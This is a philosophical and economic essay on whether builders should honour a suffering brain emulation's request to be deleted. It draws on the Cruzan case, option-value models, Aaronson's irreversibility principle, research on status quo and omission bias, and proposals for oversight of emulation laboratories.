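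## Does irreversibility justify a default against deletion?

Builders can reconsider a refusal but not a deletion, so many people would conclude that the emulation should keep running unless the case for deletion is very strong. The U.S. Supreme Court made the best-known legal version of that argument in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dep't of Health* (1990), a 5–4 decision.

### Nancy Cruzan

On the night of 11 January 1983, Nancy Cruzan lost control of her car in Jasper County, Missouri. Paramedics restarted her breathing and heartbeat at the roadside, but her brain had gone without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes, and six minutes is generally enough to cause permanent damage. After about three weeks in a coma, she entered a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient has reflexes but shows no sign of significant thought. She received food and water through a tube in her stomach.

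When it became clear that Cruzan had virtually no chance of recovering, her parents asked the hospital to stop the tube feeding, which everyone agreed would cause her death. The staff refused without a court's approval. A Missouri trial court granted approval, relying on a "somewhat serious conversation" in which Cruzan, at 25, had told a housemate that she would not want to go on living if she were sick or injured unless she could live at least halfway normally. The Missouri Supreme Court reversed because it considered such remarks unreliable evidence of what she wanted. If there was no formal living will, it required "clear and convincing" proof of the patient's wishes, the same middle standard as in *Addington*.

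The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Missouri's rule. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, assumed that a competent person has a right to refuse lifesaving food and water. But Cruzan could not choose for herself, so Missouri could require strong evidence that a choice made for her matched her own wishes. A stricter standard puts more of the risk of error on those seeking to end treatment. Missouri could set one because a mistaken decision to withdraw treatment is "not susceptible of correction", while a mistaken decision to continue it only preserves the status quo. Medical advances, new evidence of the patient's wishes, a change in the law or the patient's unexpected death might later correct that second mistake or limit its effects.

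The majority held only that the Constitution allows a state to adopt such a default, not that states should. Justice Scalia, who joined the majority, added that he did not mean it would be desirable to keep Cruzan alive if everyone were sure she wanted to die. The majority also conceded that Missouri's rule may have frustrated her actual wishes, just as requiring wills to be in writing sometimes frustrates those of the dead.

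Some of the majority's reasons apply poorly to an emulation that can speak for itself. The majority worried that relatives might fail to protect a patient, or might want something the patient would not have wanted. In the invented case, the emulation makes the request itself. The majority also assumed that competent patients may refuse treatment, so its argument for a default best fits an emulation that has lost the capacity to decide.

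The majority also held that a state may decline to judge the quality of anyone's life, and may weigh an "unqualified interest" in preserving life against the patient's own interests. Applied to an emulation, that interest would count equally against deletion however bad the emulation's existence was.

### Brennan's dissent

Justice Brennan, joined by Justices Marshall and Blackmun, rejected the majority's contrast between the two errors. From the patient's point of view, he wrote, "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable". A mistaken refusal prolongs an existence the patient would have found degrading, draws out the family's suffering, and distorts the memory the patient leaves behind. Granting the patient's wish later cannot undo that harm.

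Brennan also doubted that anyone would correct the mistake. He called the discovery of new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible", and thought patients should weigh the chance of a medical breakthrough for themselves rather than be overruled because of it. He was wrong about the evidence. Later in 1990, former colleagues told the Missouri trial court about other conversations with Cruzan, and the court again allowed her parents to have the tube removed. She died that December, nearly eight years after the crash. The default did leave room for a correction, but the correction could not undo the years she had already been kept alive.

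The majority took irreversibility to mean that no one could change the decision later, whereas Brennan took it to mean that no one could undo the harm. Builders who refuse a sound request can still change their decision, but they cannot undo the suffering. Builders who delete an emulation by mistake can do neither. The two errors therefore differ in what the builders can still do, not in whether the harm already done is permanent.

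Environmental economists have faced a similar problem. Pollution that builds up can do permanent damage, but money spent on preventing it may also be impossible to recover, so irreversibility alone does not determine whether to act now or wait.

Brennan's argument is stronger for an emulation in distress than it was for Cruzan. He described her as oblivious to her surroundings, and quoted a presidential commission's view that permanently unconscious patients feel neither pain nor pleasure. Any harm from waiting therefore had to come from indignity, her family's grief and how people would remember her. The emulation in the invented case reports constant, severe distress, so waiting a month means another month of suffering. But it has more to lose than Cruzan did, because engineers may still find and repair the fault.

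The possible corrections the majority listed also differ for an emulation. A repair is the equivalent of a medical advance, and the builders can look for new evidence of the emulation's wishes by talking to it, though a fault may distort its answers. But an emulation with backups is unlikely to die unexpectedly, so death is unlikely to limit the effects of a mistaken refusal to delete it.

Brennan also objected to how Missouri treated the evidence. To stop treatment, the family needed clear and convincing proof that Cruzan had made a specific choice about treatment while she was competent, but nobody had to prove that she would want to continue. He thought that a court worried about one-sided evidence should look for more, for example by appointing an independent guardian to question friends, relatives and doctors and to uncover conflicts of interest. The guardian in Cruzan's case had concluded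 that she would want to stop.

If the builders demand stronger proof before deleting an emulation without investigating more thoroughly, they will make fewer mistaken deletions but more mistaken refusals. An investigator with full access to the scan and no stake in the result could reduce both errors.

### What a month's wait is worth

Economists have a more exact version of the majority's argument. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land. People who leave the land alone can still develop it later, once they know more about what it is worth in its natural state, but people who develop it cannot restore it. Leaving it alone has an extra value, usually called option value, because it lets people use what they learn. This value does not depend on any dislike of risk. Henry (1974) made a similar argument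 in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the idea to business investment. A firm should commit to an irreversible project only when waiting costs more than the expected value of the information gained.

None of these economists was writing about emulations, but the builders can use the same rule. Suppose they could delete the emulation now, or search for a fault for a month and then delete it unless the search shows that its request is unsound. Let s be the suffering in a month's wait if the request is sound, and let d be the chance that the month exposes an unsound request. If the request is sound, which has probability p, waiting costs s. If it is unsound, waiting has a chance d of preventing a loss of L. Waiting is therefore better than deleting now when

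ps < (1 − p)dL

The left-hand side is the harm that Brennan said nobody could undo, and the right-hand side is the value of the majority's chance to correct a mistake.

Suppose the probability p that deletion is right is 0.8, and a mistaken deletion is as bad as 100 months of suffering, so L is 100. If the emulation would otherwise suffer for ten years, S is 120 and the usual threshold is 100/220, or about 0.45. Because p exceeds this threshold, builders who had to choose between deletion and permanent refusal should delete the emulation. But if a month's wait would reveal a mistaken request with probability d = 0.1, waiting adds 0.8 months of expected suffering and avoids an expected loss equivalent to 2 months of suffering, so they should wait first.

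Each month that the search finds nothing, the odds that the request is sound grow by a factor of 1/0.9, because a month of searching would have exposed 10% of unsound requests. The case for waiting weakens as those odds rise.

| Months already waited | p | Expected cost of another month | Expected benefit of another month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.54 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
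| 8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Nine monthly waits are worthwhile, and then the default expires. If the search has found nothing by then, the builders should delete the emulation.

Deleting the emulation immediately has an expected loss of 20. Waiting up to nine months while the search runs reduces this to about 15, roughly half from suffering and half from unsound requests that the search misses. Any limit from six to twelve months gives a total within half a point of that. But if the builders let the search run for two years, the expected loss is about 21, which is worse than deleting the emulation immediately. If they never grant the request, the expected loss is 96.

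If the suffering is ten times as intense, each month of waiting does 8 units of harm and still only 2 units of good, so the builders should not wait at all. With these numbers, even the first month of waiting does more harm than good once the suffering is more than 2.5 times as intense as in the original example.

The condition for waiting can also be written as

p < L/(L + s/d)

This is the usual threshold with s/d in place of S. The search takes an average of 1/d months to expose a fault that it can find, so s/d is how much an emulation with a sound request would suffer in that time. Here s/d is 10, which raises the threshold from 0.45 to 0.91. Option value therefore supports a demanding standard of proof, but only while the search continues and only if it is fairly quick. If the builders have already raised L because deletion is permanent, adding a waiting period for the same reason would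 count permanence twice.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Irreversibility justifies waiting only if the builders can learn something in the meantime. If d is zero, another month brings suffering and no benefit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that uncertainty and the prospect of learning favour the choice that keeps options open if information is more valuable to a decision-maker who has more flexibility to use it. Builders who have stopped searching, or who would refuse the request whatever they found, gain nothing from that flexibility.

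The search may also become less useful over time. Suppose half of all unsound requests come from faults that no available test can detect, and each month exposes 20% of the detectable ones that remain. The first month is as informative as before, but only five months of waiting are worthwhile. By then p is about 0.86, and more waiting could never raise it above 0.89. The builders should stop waiting because another month would teach them too little, even though they are less sure than the builders in the original example were after nine months.

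Information may instead arrive all at once. If a new test will be ready in six months and expose 60% of unsound requests, waiting only the first month achieves nothing. Waiting all six months loses 4.8 and gains 12. So the builders need to compare complete plans, not just decide each month whether to wait another.

A search for faults can also wrongly discredit a sound request. If there is a 1% chance of this each month, and the builders would then refuse permanently, only two waits are worthwhile instead of nine. A search prone to this error can therefore be a reason to wait less, even if it is good at finding real faults.

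Deletion also has to remain possible after the wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) points out that most business investments are largely irreversible but can be delayed, which lets a firm wait for new information before committing. The builders' plan likewise assumes that they can still delete the emulation later. But a new owner might refuse to honour the plan, a legislature might ban deletion, or the emulation might become too damaged to repeat its request and so lose its chance of a hearing.

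If there is a 2% chance each month that the refusal becomes permanent for some such reason, waiting even one month has an expected harm of about 2.7 and an expected benefit of about 2.4, so the builders should delete the emulation immediately. The benefit includes the chance that a permanent refusal blocks an unsound request. The builders could make waiting worthwhile again by giving an independent trustee the power to delete the emulation on a fixed date unless the search finds a fault.

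The builders must also limit the suffering during the wait. They have to measure s in the time the emulation experiences, which means they can reduce it by slowing the emulation down. At a tenth of normal speed, s is 0.1 and 31 monthly waits are worthwhile, if the engineers can still search as quickly. Over those 31 months, the emulation would experience about three.

The builders also should not wait merely because the suffering is probably moderate. If s is probably 1 but has a 1% chance of being 1,000, its expected value is about 11, which is too high to justify waiting. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively recommend designing digital minds and their environments so that the minds never spend time far below the point where existence is neither good nor bad. An emulation left in agony during a nine-month search would spend all nine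 months below that point.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the case for keeping options open can fail when people are very reluctant to trade well-being in one period for well-being in another. An emulation might similarly believe that no later happiness could make up for months of agony. If it is right, the chance of a repair is worth less to it than we would calculate by adding up the good and bad months, so L is smaller and the wait should be shorter.

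If the emulation feels nothing while paused, a pause reduces s almost to zero and is better than immediate deletion for as long as the builders might still learn something. They could study the saved state and the original scan without running the emulation, although any test that needed it awake would bring back some of the suffering. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems to revive them later and improve their lives, and suggest this might justify spending about 0.1% of the budget. But someone might steal a stored emulation and run it. If the chance of this leading to ten years of agony is one in a thousand each month, s is 0.12, and the default expires after 29 months instead of nine.

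### Destroying something irreplaceable

Option value is a reason to delay deletion for the emulation's own sake. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, computer scientist Scott Aaronson's essay on physics and free will, gives a reason that concerns everyone else. It explores whether brains, unlike computer programs, might be impossible to copy or fully predict. Aaronson worries that this difference could seem to excuse shooting a humanoid robot that was pleading for its life.

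Aaronson's answer is the principle that knowledge or thoughts should not be irreversibly destroyed, "except possibly by their owner". The destruction is worse if the thing is more valuable, took longer to create, or is harder to replace. Aaronson uses this principle to explain why it is wrong to murder someone, hunt a species to extinction, or burn the Library of Alexandria. He thinks deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder because it deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experiences. If other copies exist, deleting one is, in his view, at worst like damaging property.

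Aaronson considers it a great advantage that the principle can be applied without knowing whether the emulation is conscious. But the principle therefore applies equally to a miserable emulation and a happy one if both are equally valuable and equally hard to replace.

Like other people's interest in keeping a useful emulation running, society's loss counts against deletion even when the request is sound. If we call this loss U, the threshold becomes

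(L + U)/(L + S)

With L at 100 and S at 120, a U of 20 raises the threshold from 0.45 to 0.55. If U is 120 or more, the threshold is at least 1 and no request can succeed. A default based on U would not expire when the builders stopped learning, unlike one based on option value.

The builders could reduce U by recording what the emulation knows before deleting it, if it is willing and able to talk. In the invented case, they may also still have the scan. If they do, then by Aaronson's standard of what is hard to replace, deletion would permanently destroy only six weeks of experience, nearly all of it distress. The emulation might want the scan destroyed too, because another emulation made from it would probably suffer in the same way.

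### The creature with no end in sight

Wei Dai objected to Aaronson's principle in the LessWrong discussion of his own 2018 post, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*. Dai imagines a universe with only two computers, each containing one virtual creature. One creature can press a button to blow up the other computer and get a small reward. It has never had access to the other creature's knowledge, so it would lose nothing irreplaceable. If killing is wrong only because it deprives the rest of society of irreplaceable knowledge, the creature should press the button.

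In Dai's second case, the creature with the button can read the other's knowledge and experiences, and the other is suffering terribly with no end in sight. Aaronson's reasoning now implies that the first creature should not press the button, because the other is a unique store of information and its suffering does not matter. Dai thinks we should probably consider what the creatures experience. Dai is unsure, but suggests that ending them might be right if the rest of their lives would contain more bad than good and their value to society did not make up for it.

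Another participant replied that Aaronson's principle fits many real situations even if it fails in imaginary ones. That is a reasonable answer to the first case, since real minds are rarely cut off from everyone else, but a poor one to the second, because a suffering emulation whose builders find it useful and can read its memory is close to this report's invented case.

Dai also denies that refusing to end a mind is automatically the safe choice. If a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient, someone who refuses to shut it down may waste resources that could have created more value elsewhere. When an emulation is in agony, such caution mainly harms the emulation itself.

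### Does the emulation own its thoughts?

Unlike Dai's second creature, the emulation in the invented case has asked to die. Whether Aaronson's exception covers its request depends on who owns its thoughts.

Thoughts more plausibly belong to whoever thinks them, so the emulation owns its thoughts, including the memories it began with. The company may own the computers and the data, but if that made it the owner of the thoughts too, the exception would allow it to delete a contented emulation, and Aaronson could no longer compare deletion with murder. A living donor would lose none of their own memories if the builders deleted the emulation.

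If a writer asks a friend to burn some private letters, the decision to destroy them is still the writer's. Similarly, the decision to delete an emulation at its request would still be the emulation's. Someone could object that the builders, not the owner, would be destroying the thoughts. The law often draws a similar line, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Cruzan* that most American states punish people who assist a suicide. But the emulation needs help only because the builders control the machines and backups. They can hardly take away its power to act and then argue that the exception applies only to those who act for themselves.

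The exception requires the decision to be the emulation's own. A wish caused directly by a scanning fault doesn't qualify, so the builders still have to assess the emulation's capacity. But they wouldn't have to show that deletion was good for it, because owners are normally free to destroy valuable things for bad reasons. The exception could therefore cover an unsound request, such as one from a clear-headed emulation that refuses to wait for a repair due next month, though Aaronson's "possibly" leaves room to disagree.

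The exception also fits badly with Aaronson's reason for the principle. If deletion is wrong because society loses something irreplaceable, the owner's consent does not reduce the loss. Readers lose as much when a novelist burns the only copy of her manuscript as when an arsonist does. Anyone who accepts the exception must therefore think that people's authority over their own minds can outweigh society's interest in preserving those minds. On that view, U cannot be large enough to outweigh every request.

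A badly damaged emulation that repeats "delete me" as it repeats other phrases has made no such decision, so the exception does not cover it. Aaronson's principle would then forbid deletion no matter how much the emulation was suffering, the result Dai objected to. Option value would justify only a temporary default against deletion. The builders could use the same calculation, with p as the probability that continuing would be worse for the emulation than ending. They would stop waiting once another month of searching was likely to do it more harm than good.

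## Is a default against deletion a bias?

Two committees might both refuse to delete the emulation in its first month, one because engineers may still find a fault and the other because its members dislike changing anything. Nobody could tell the committees apart until the facts changed. If the engineers finished searching and found no fault, or the suffering became ten times worse, the first committee would have to reconsider, while the second would keep refusing.

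Psychologists have studied two habits of judgement that could explain the second committee's refusal: preferring whatever already exists, and preferring harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting.

### Status quo bias

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. The word "inappropriate" is needed because people often have good reasons to leave things alone. Change can be expensive, and its results can be hard to predict.

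Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of imaginary decisions. In one, students chose among four ways for a safety commission to divide its budget between safer cars and safer highways. Some students were told that one of the four splits was the current policy, and others were not. When the current policy was to spend 70% on cars, 25 of 48 students (52%) chose that split. It was chosen by 5 of 28 students (18%) when no current policy was given and by 13 of 80 (16%) when a different split was the current policy.

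Extrapolating from all their results, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that an option only 39% of people would otherwise choose could narrowly win a two-way vote if it were the status quo. A large oversight body with the same bias could keep an emulation running even though six in ten members would have favoured deletion if neither option were the status quo.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the decisions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias in the choices about budgets, investments and jobs, but little of it when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered. They suggest that changing the colour costs nothing and brings no surprises, whereas someone offered a new job may imagine drawbacks the description left out. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be ordinary prudence.

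An emulation would lose about as much from deletion as it could from any change, so reluctance to delete is not in itself evidence of bias. But L already includes that loss, and the calculation of how long to wait includes the value of learning more. Any further reluctance without a separate reason would be status quo bias.

### Omission bias

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) reports the classic experiment on omission bias. John, a club tennis player, is about to face the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one version, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In both versions, John wants Ivan to get ill, and Ivan does. Participants still often rated harmful omissions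 like John's silence as less immoral than harmful acts, and those who did tended to think that omissions do not cause outcomes.

The original 57 participants read all the versions, which may have encouraged them to look for differences. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore showed each of 313 Americans only one version. Those who read that John recommended the dressing rated him 0.45 standard deviations more immoral than did those who read about the omission. The gap was 0.47 in a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or stays silent. With a gap of that size, about two-thirds of people judging the act would rate it worse than the average rating for the omission.

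Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 21 samples and also found an average effect of 0.45, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions, so someone deciding about an emulation might have less of this bias than the public that later judges the decision.

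### Reversing the starting point

Bostrom and Ord designed their test for the debate about enhancing human intelligence. Many people think that raising everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good, and most of them would also oppose lowering it. They must then believe that the present level happens to be about the best. Bostrom and Ord argue that anyone who thinks a change in either direction would be bad must explain why the current position cannot be improved. Otherwise we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

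This test needs a quantity that can go up or down, such as the emulation's running speed. Most people would object to running an emulation in constant distress at twice its current speed. Anyone who also objects to halving the speed needs to explain why the current speed is best. One possible reason is that the engineers' tests would take twice as long at half speed.

Bostrom and Ord's second version, the Double Reversal Test, takes such drawbacks into account. Suppose new hardware is about to double the emulation's speed, and the engineers install a limiter to keep it at normal speed. A year later the company removes the hardware, so the emulation would run at half speed with the limiter on. If the engineers would still leave the limiter on, all things considered, they had a strong reason to halve the emulation's speed even before the upgrade.

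Stopping the emulation is a yes-or-no choice, and the closest test for that comes from intensive care. *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* (Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu, 2019) describes a hypothetical baby, Paula, born at 23 weeks with about a 40% chance of survival. Her doctors would have agreed not to resuscitate her, but the birth was too quick for her parents to think it over. A week later her chances are the same, and her parents ask the doctors to stop treatment. The doctors refuse, because they want a much worse prognosis before they will withdraw treatment. The paper calls this reluctance withdrawal aversion. It suggests that doctors imagine an identical patient arriving tomorrow and, if they would be prepared not to start treating that patient, be prepared to stop treating this one.

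Suppose a power cut stopped the emulation in the invented case overnight and left its saved state intact. The engineers have learned nothing new since yesterday, and they have no repair to try and no test that needs the emulation awake. Hardly anyone would think it right to restart it into the same distress after it had asked every day to be deleted. If restarting it would be wrong, the fact that it was running yesterday was not a good enough reason to keep it running.

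The power cut only tests the preference for running the emulation over pausing it. To test the preference for storing it over deleting it, suppose a disk failure has destroyed every copy, but a specialist firm can recover the exact state and store it. The builders might pay for this because they expect a repair within a few years. Their objection to deletion is then based on option value, and it should weaken if the repair becomes less likely. If they would see no point in recovering the emulation, they need to explain why they would refuse to delete it.

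### Reasons the direction might matter

Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's test applies to fewer cases than they thought, and that they overlooked a way to justify a preference for the status quo. At least three reasons might justify treating the running emulation differently from the paused one.

Ending a life may be worse than not resuming one. McGee and Carter, in *Withdrawing and withholding treatment are not always morally equivalent*, reject the view that stopping treatment is always equivalent to not starting it. Ursin, in *Withholding and Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment*, questions whether the difference that medical staff perceive is merely a bias. Even Wilkinson and colleagues accept some exceptions to equivalence. Taking back a patient's artificial leg seems worse than never providing one, and removing a pacemaker from an unwilling patient would mean operating by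 force. But these exceptions protect people who want to keep what they have, whereas the emulation wants to stop, so keeping it running is the intrusion.

A permanent pause deprives the emulation of as many good years as deletion does, so any remaining difference between the two must come from the wrong of killing someone whose consent may be defective. The builders can add that wrong to L, as long as they count it only once. It is then a reason for caution rather than a bias, and a high enough p can still outweigh it.

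The builders might also say that refusing is an omission while deleting is an act. The tennis experiment does not refute them, because it showed that people judge acts more harshly than omissions but did not show that they are wrong to do so. Żuradzki and Nowak (2019) complain in *Withdrawal Aversion as a Useful Heuristic for Critical Care Decisions* that some philosophers who care mainly about consequences relabel other people's moral reasons as cognitive biases.

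When others keep an emulation running, it is unclear whether refusing its request for deletion is an act or an omission. Suppose the software paused the emulation at the end of each month unless an engineer renewed its run. Refusing the request would then require someone to act, and doing nothing would stop the suffering. Wilkinson and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for patients, in which treatment ends after a set period unless somebody decides to extend it. The emulation's suffering and prospects are the same whether the software continues or pauses by default, so a builder who would refuse the request in the first case but let the run lapse in the second is probably reacting to the default.

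The last justification is that a general rule protects emulations from bad decisions. Żuradzki and Nowak defend doctors' reluctance to withdraw treatment as a rule of thumb that works well when people must decide quickly and know little. They also point out that Wilkinson and colleagues cite no evidence that this reluctance harms patients. But builders are under less time pressure than doctors in intensive care, so they need a rule of thumb less.

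A rule against deletion would also stop a laboratory from deleting its failed emulations and claiming to do so out of mercy. How much the rule helped would depend on the practice it replaced. With L at 6 and S at 5, a complete ban does less harm than a careless laboratory that grants every request only if fewer than 55% of the requests are sound. A ban also would not protect an emulation from a laboratory that wants to keep it in agony.

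### Mistakes that stay hidden

Builders who refuse to delete an emulation can hear it complain every day, whether or not they were right to refuse, but a deleted emulation can never show them that its deletion was a mistake.

Suppose a laboratory grants 50 requests and refuses 50. Fifteen of the requests it grants are unsound, but it never finds out. Of those it refuses, 20 are sound and 30 are unsound. Engineers repair ten of the emulations that made unsound requests, and those ten are then glad they were refused. The other 40 refused emulations keep asking for deletion. The staff might conclude that 80% of their refusals and none of their deletions were mistakes, when the true figures are 40% and 30%.

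If the laboratory lowered its threshold for deletion a little whenever a refusal seemed to have been a mistake, it would delete more readily over time. Only emulations that it had repaired, not those it had deleted, could give it a reason to raise the threshold again, and it would repair fewer of them if it deleted sooner.

The staff could correct for this by estimating what they cannot observe, as the TRACK-TBI researchers did with patients who had stayed on treatment. Before each deletion, the staff could save test results detailed enough to reveal a fault but not detailed enough to run the emulation again. When a better test became available, they could apply it to the old results and count the unsound requests they had granted.

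Fear of blame could also make the same staff too reluctant to delete, because a deletion is dated and signed, while a refusal may never be noticed outside the laboratory. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, argue that the way others judge people's behavior can explain why they prefer omissions. On that view, an engineer who thought deletion was right might still refuse because relatives and journalists would forgive a refusal more readily.

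People who make this decision also have reason to fear being blamed for bad luck. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students rated decisions about medicine or gambling more favourably when they turned out well, even though the students knew everything the decision-maker had known. An engineer who deletes an emulation when p is 0.95 may look reckless if a colleague working from the original scan finds a repair a month later.

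The table shows how these pressures could affect someone who cares only about avoiding blame. The expected blame for each error takes the place of L or S.

| What the decision-maker expects | Threshold for granting |
|---|---|
| Blame is ten times worse for a mistaken deletion, and both errors are equally likely to come to light | 0.91 |
| Blame is equally bad, but 5% of mistaken deletions come to light and 50% of mistaken refusals do | 0.09 |
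| Blame is ten times worse for a mistaken deletion, and the errors come to light at those unequal rates | 0.50 |

In the bottom row the two distortions happen to offset each other, giving a threshold near the 0.55 that L and S would justify. An organisation could not rely on this, because making mistaken deletions easier to discover without also making the blame more even would move the threshold back towards 0.91.

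### What the laboratory stands to gain

Deciders have interests other than avoiding blame. Suppose L is 6, S is 5 and p is 0.70, so an impartial decision-maker would grant the request. One laboratory expects research worth 4 on the same scale from keeping the emulation, so it acts as though the threshold were 0.91 and refuses, which it can describe as caution. A second would save the equivalent of 4 in running costs and embarrassment by deleting the emulation, so it acts as though the threshold were 0.18 and grants the request, which it can describe as compassion. The second laboratory happens to reach the right answer, but it would also have deleted the emulation if p had been 0.20.

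A laboratory that wants to keep its emulation may dismiss the emulation's distress as a software fault. There may well be a fault, but the emulation could still be suffering, just as people with nerve damage can feel pain. One way to check for bias is to ask how the laboratory would treat a positive report. If it would publish "I feel fine" as evidence of success, it cannot dismiss "I am in agony" as meaningless output unless it can identify a fault that affects only the second report.

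Chomanski explains why emulations would be unusually exposed to such motives. He adapts a definition from Nicholas Vrousalis, under which one party is extremely vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish, can get it only from the other party, and the other party is free to withhold it. Vulnerability is less extreme if more parties can meet the need, the need is less important, or rules limit the other party's discretion. Chomanski is concerned with what an emulation needs to live well, but an emulation that wants to be deleted is just as vulnerable, because only its operators can end its suffering and they are free to refuse.

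Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child for a man called Balthasar, on condition that Balthasar holds a device that can alter the child's mind or kill it instantly. Balthasar could accept if everyone always acted justly, but accepting would clearly be wrong if everyone enjoyed cruelty. In the real world, most people are neither perfectly just nor sadistic but look after themselves first, so the answer depends on what stops Balthasar from misusing the device.

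The same is true of anyone appointed to watch Balthasar, so Chomanski doubts that adding a supervisor solves the problem. Several studies found that investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. Research ethics boards are the obvious model for overseeing emulations, but no workable criteria exist for judging how well the boards protect research subjects. Sandberg has suggested giving emulations legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on. Chomanski replies that ordinary, self-interested people would have to enforce those rights too.

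Chomanski's preferred remedy is competition. Emulations that earn money could pay rival agencies to protect them and switch if the service was bad, or they could choose which country to belong to. This would help many emulations but may not help one that wants to be deleted. An emulation in constant agony might earn nothing to pay an agency with, and an agency funded by fees loses income whenever a client is deleted.

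Letting the emulation move to another operator could still improve the evidence about why it asks for deletion. If it stopped asking after the move, its treatment by the first operator was probably the cause. If it kept asking, the builders could rule that explanation out. The move would have to leave no copy behind, or the emulation would have one more copy to get deleted.

Chomanski proposes letting people sue on behalf of animal emulations, which cannot sign contracts, and keep part of the damages. This may suit a badly damaged human emulation better than competition would. If the law covered both errors, outsiders would have a motive to look for emulations left in needless agony and for ones a laboratory had wrongly deleted. They could prove a wrongful deletion only if the laboratory had to keep its test results. Chomanski also warns that people who profit from finding abuse may want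 it to happen.

### Three tests for a default

To justify a default against deletion, its supporters should state in advance what evidence would overturn it. Wilkinson and colleagues advise doctors to set goals when treatment begins and to decide which signs would lead them to stop. Builders could similarly write down, before the emulation first runs, which assessments it would have to pass before they granted a deletion request and how long they would search for a fault. If they say they need to be more certain, they should also say how certain and what could make them so. A laboratory inclined to delete should likewise say what finding would make it refuse.

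The default should also weaken as the suffering lengthens, unless the builders have learned something that strengthens it. A long wait is evidence about how long mistaken refusals last, although past suffering is not itself a reason for deletion, because deletion cannot undo it. In the earlier example with ten-year lives, builders who thought they had a 90% chance of correcting a mistaken refusal after one year had a threshold of 0.86. If the year passes and they have no better way of recognising a sound request, they can no longer expect that correction, and the threshold should fall to 0.55. News that a repair will be ready next month would be a good reason to keep the threshold high. A default that stays at 0.86 for years without such news fails the test.

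Finally, the builders should still be able to endorse the default if the starting point were reversed. Those who want to keep the emulation running should ask whether they would restart it after a power cut, and those who want to delete it should ask whether they would leave it lost after a disk failure if recovering it were free. A laboratory that would recover the emulation in that case, but wants to delete it now, probably wants to save money on electricity. Passing this test shows only that a position is consistent, since someone willing to restart the emulation into agony would also pass and would still have to justify the agony.
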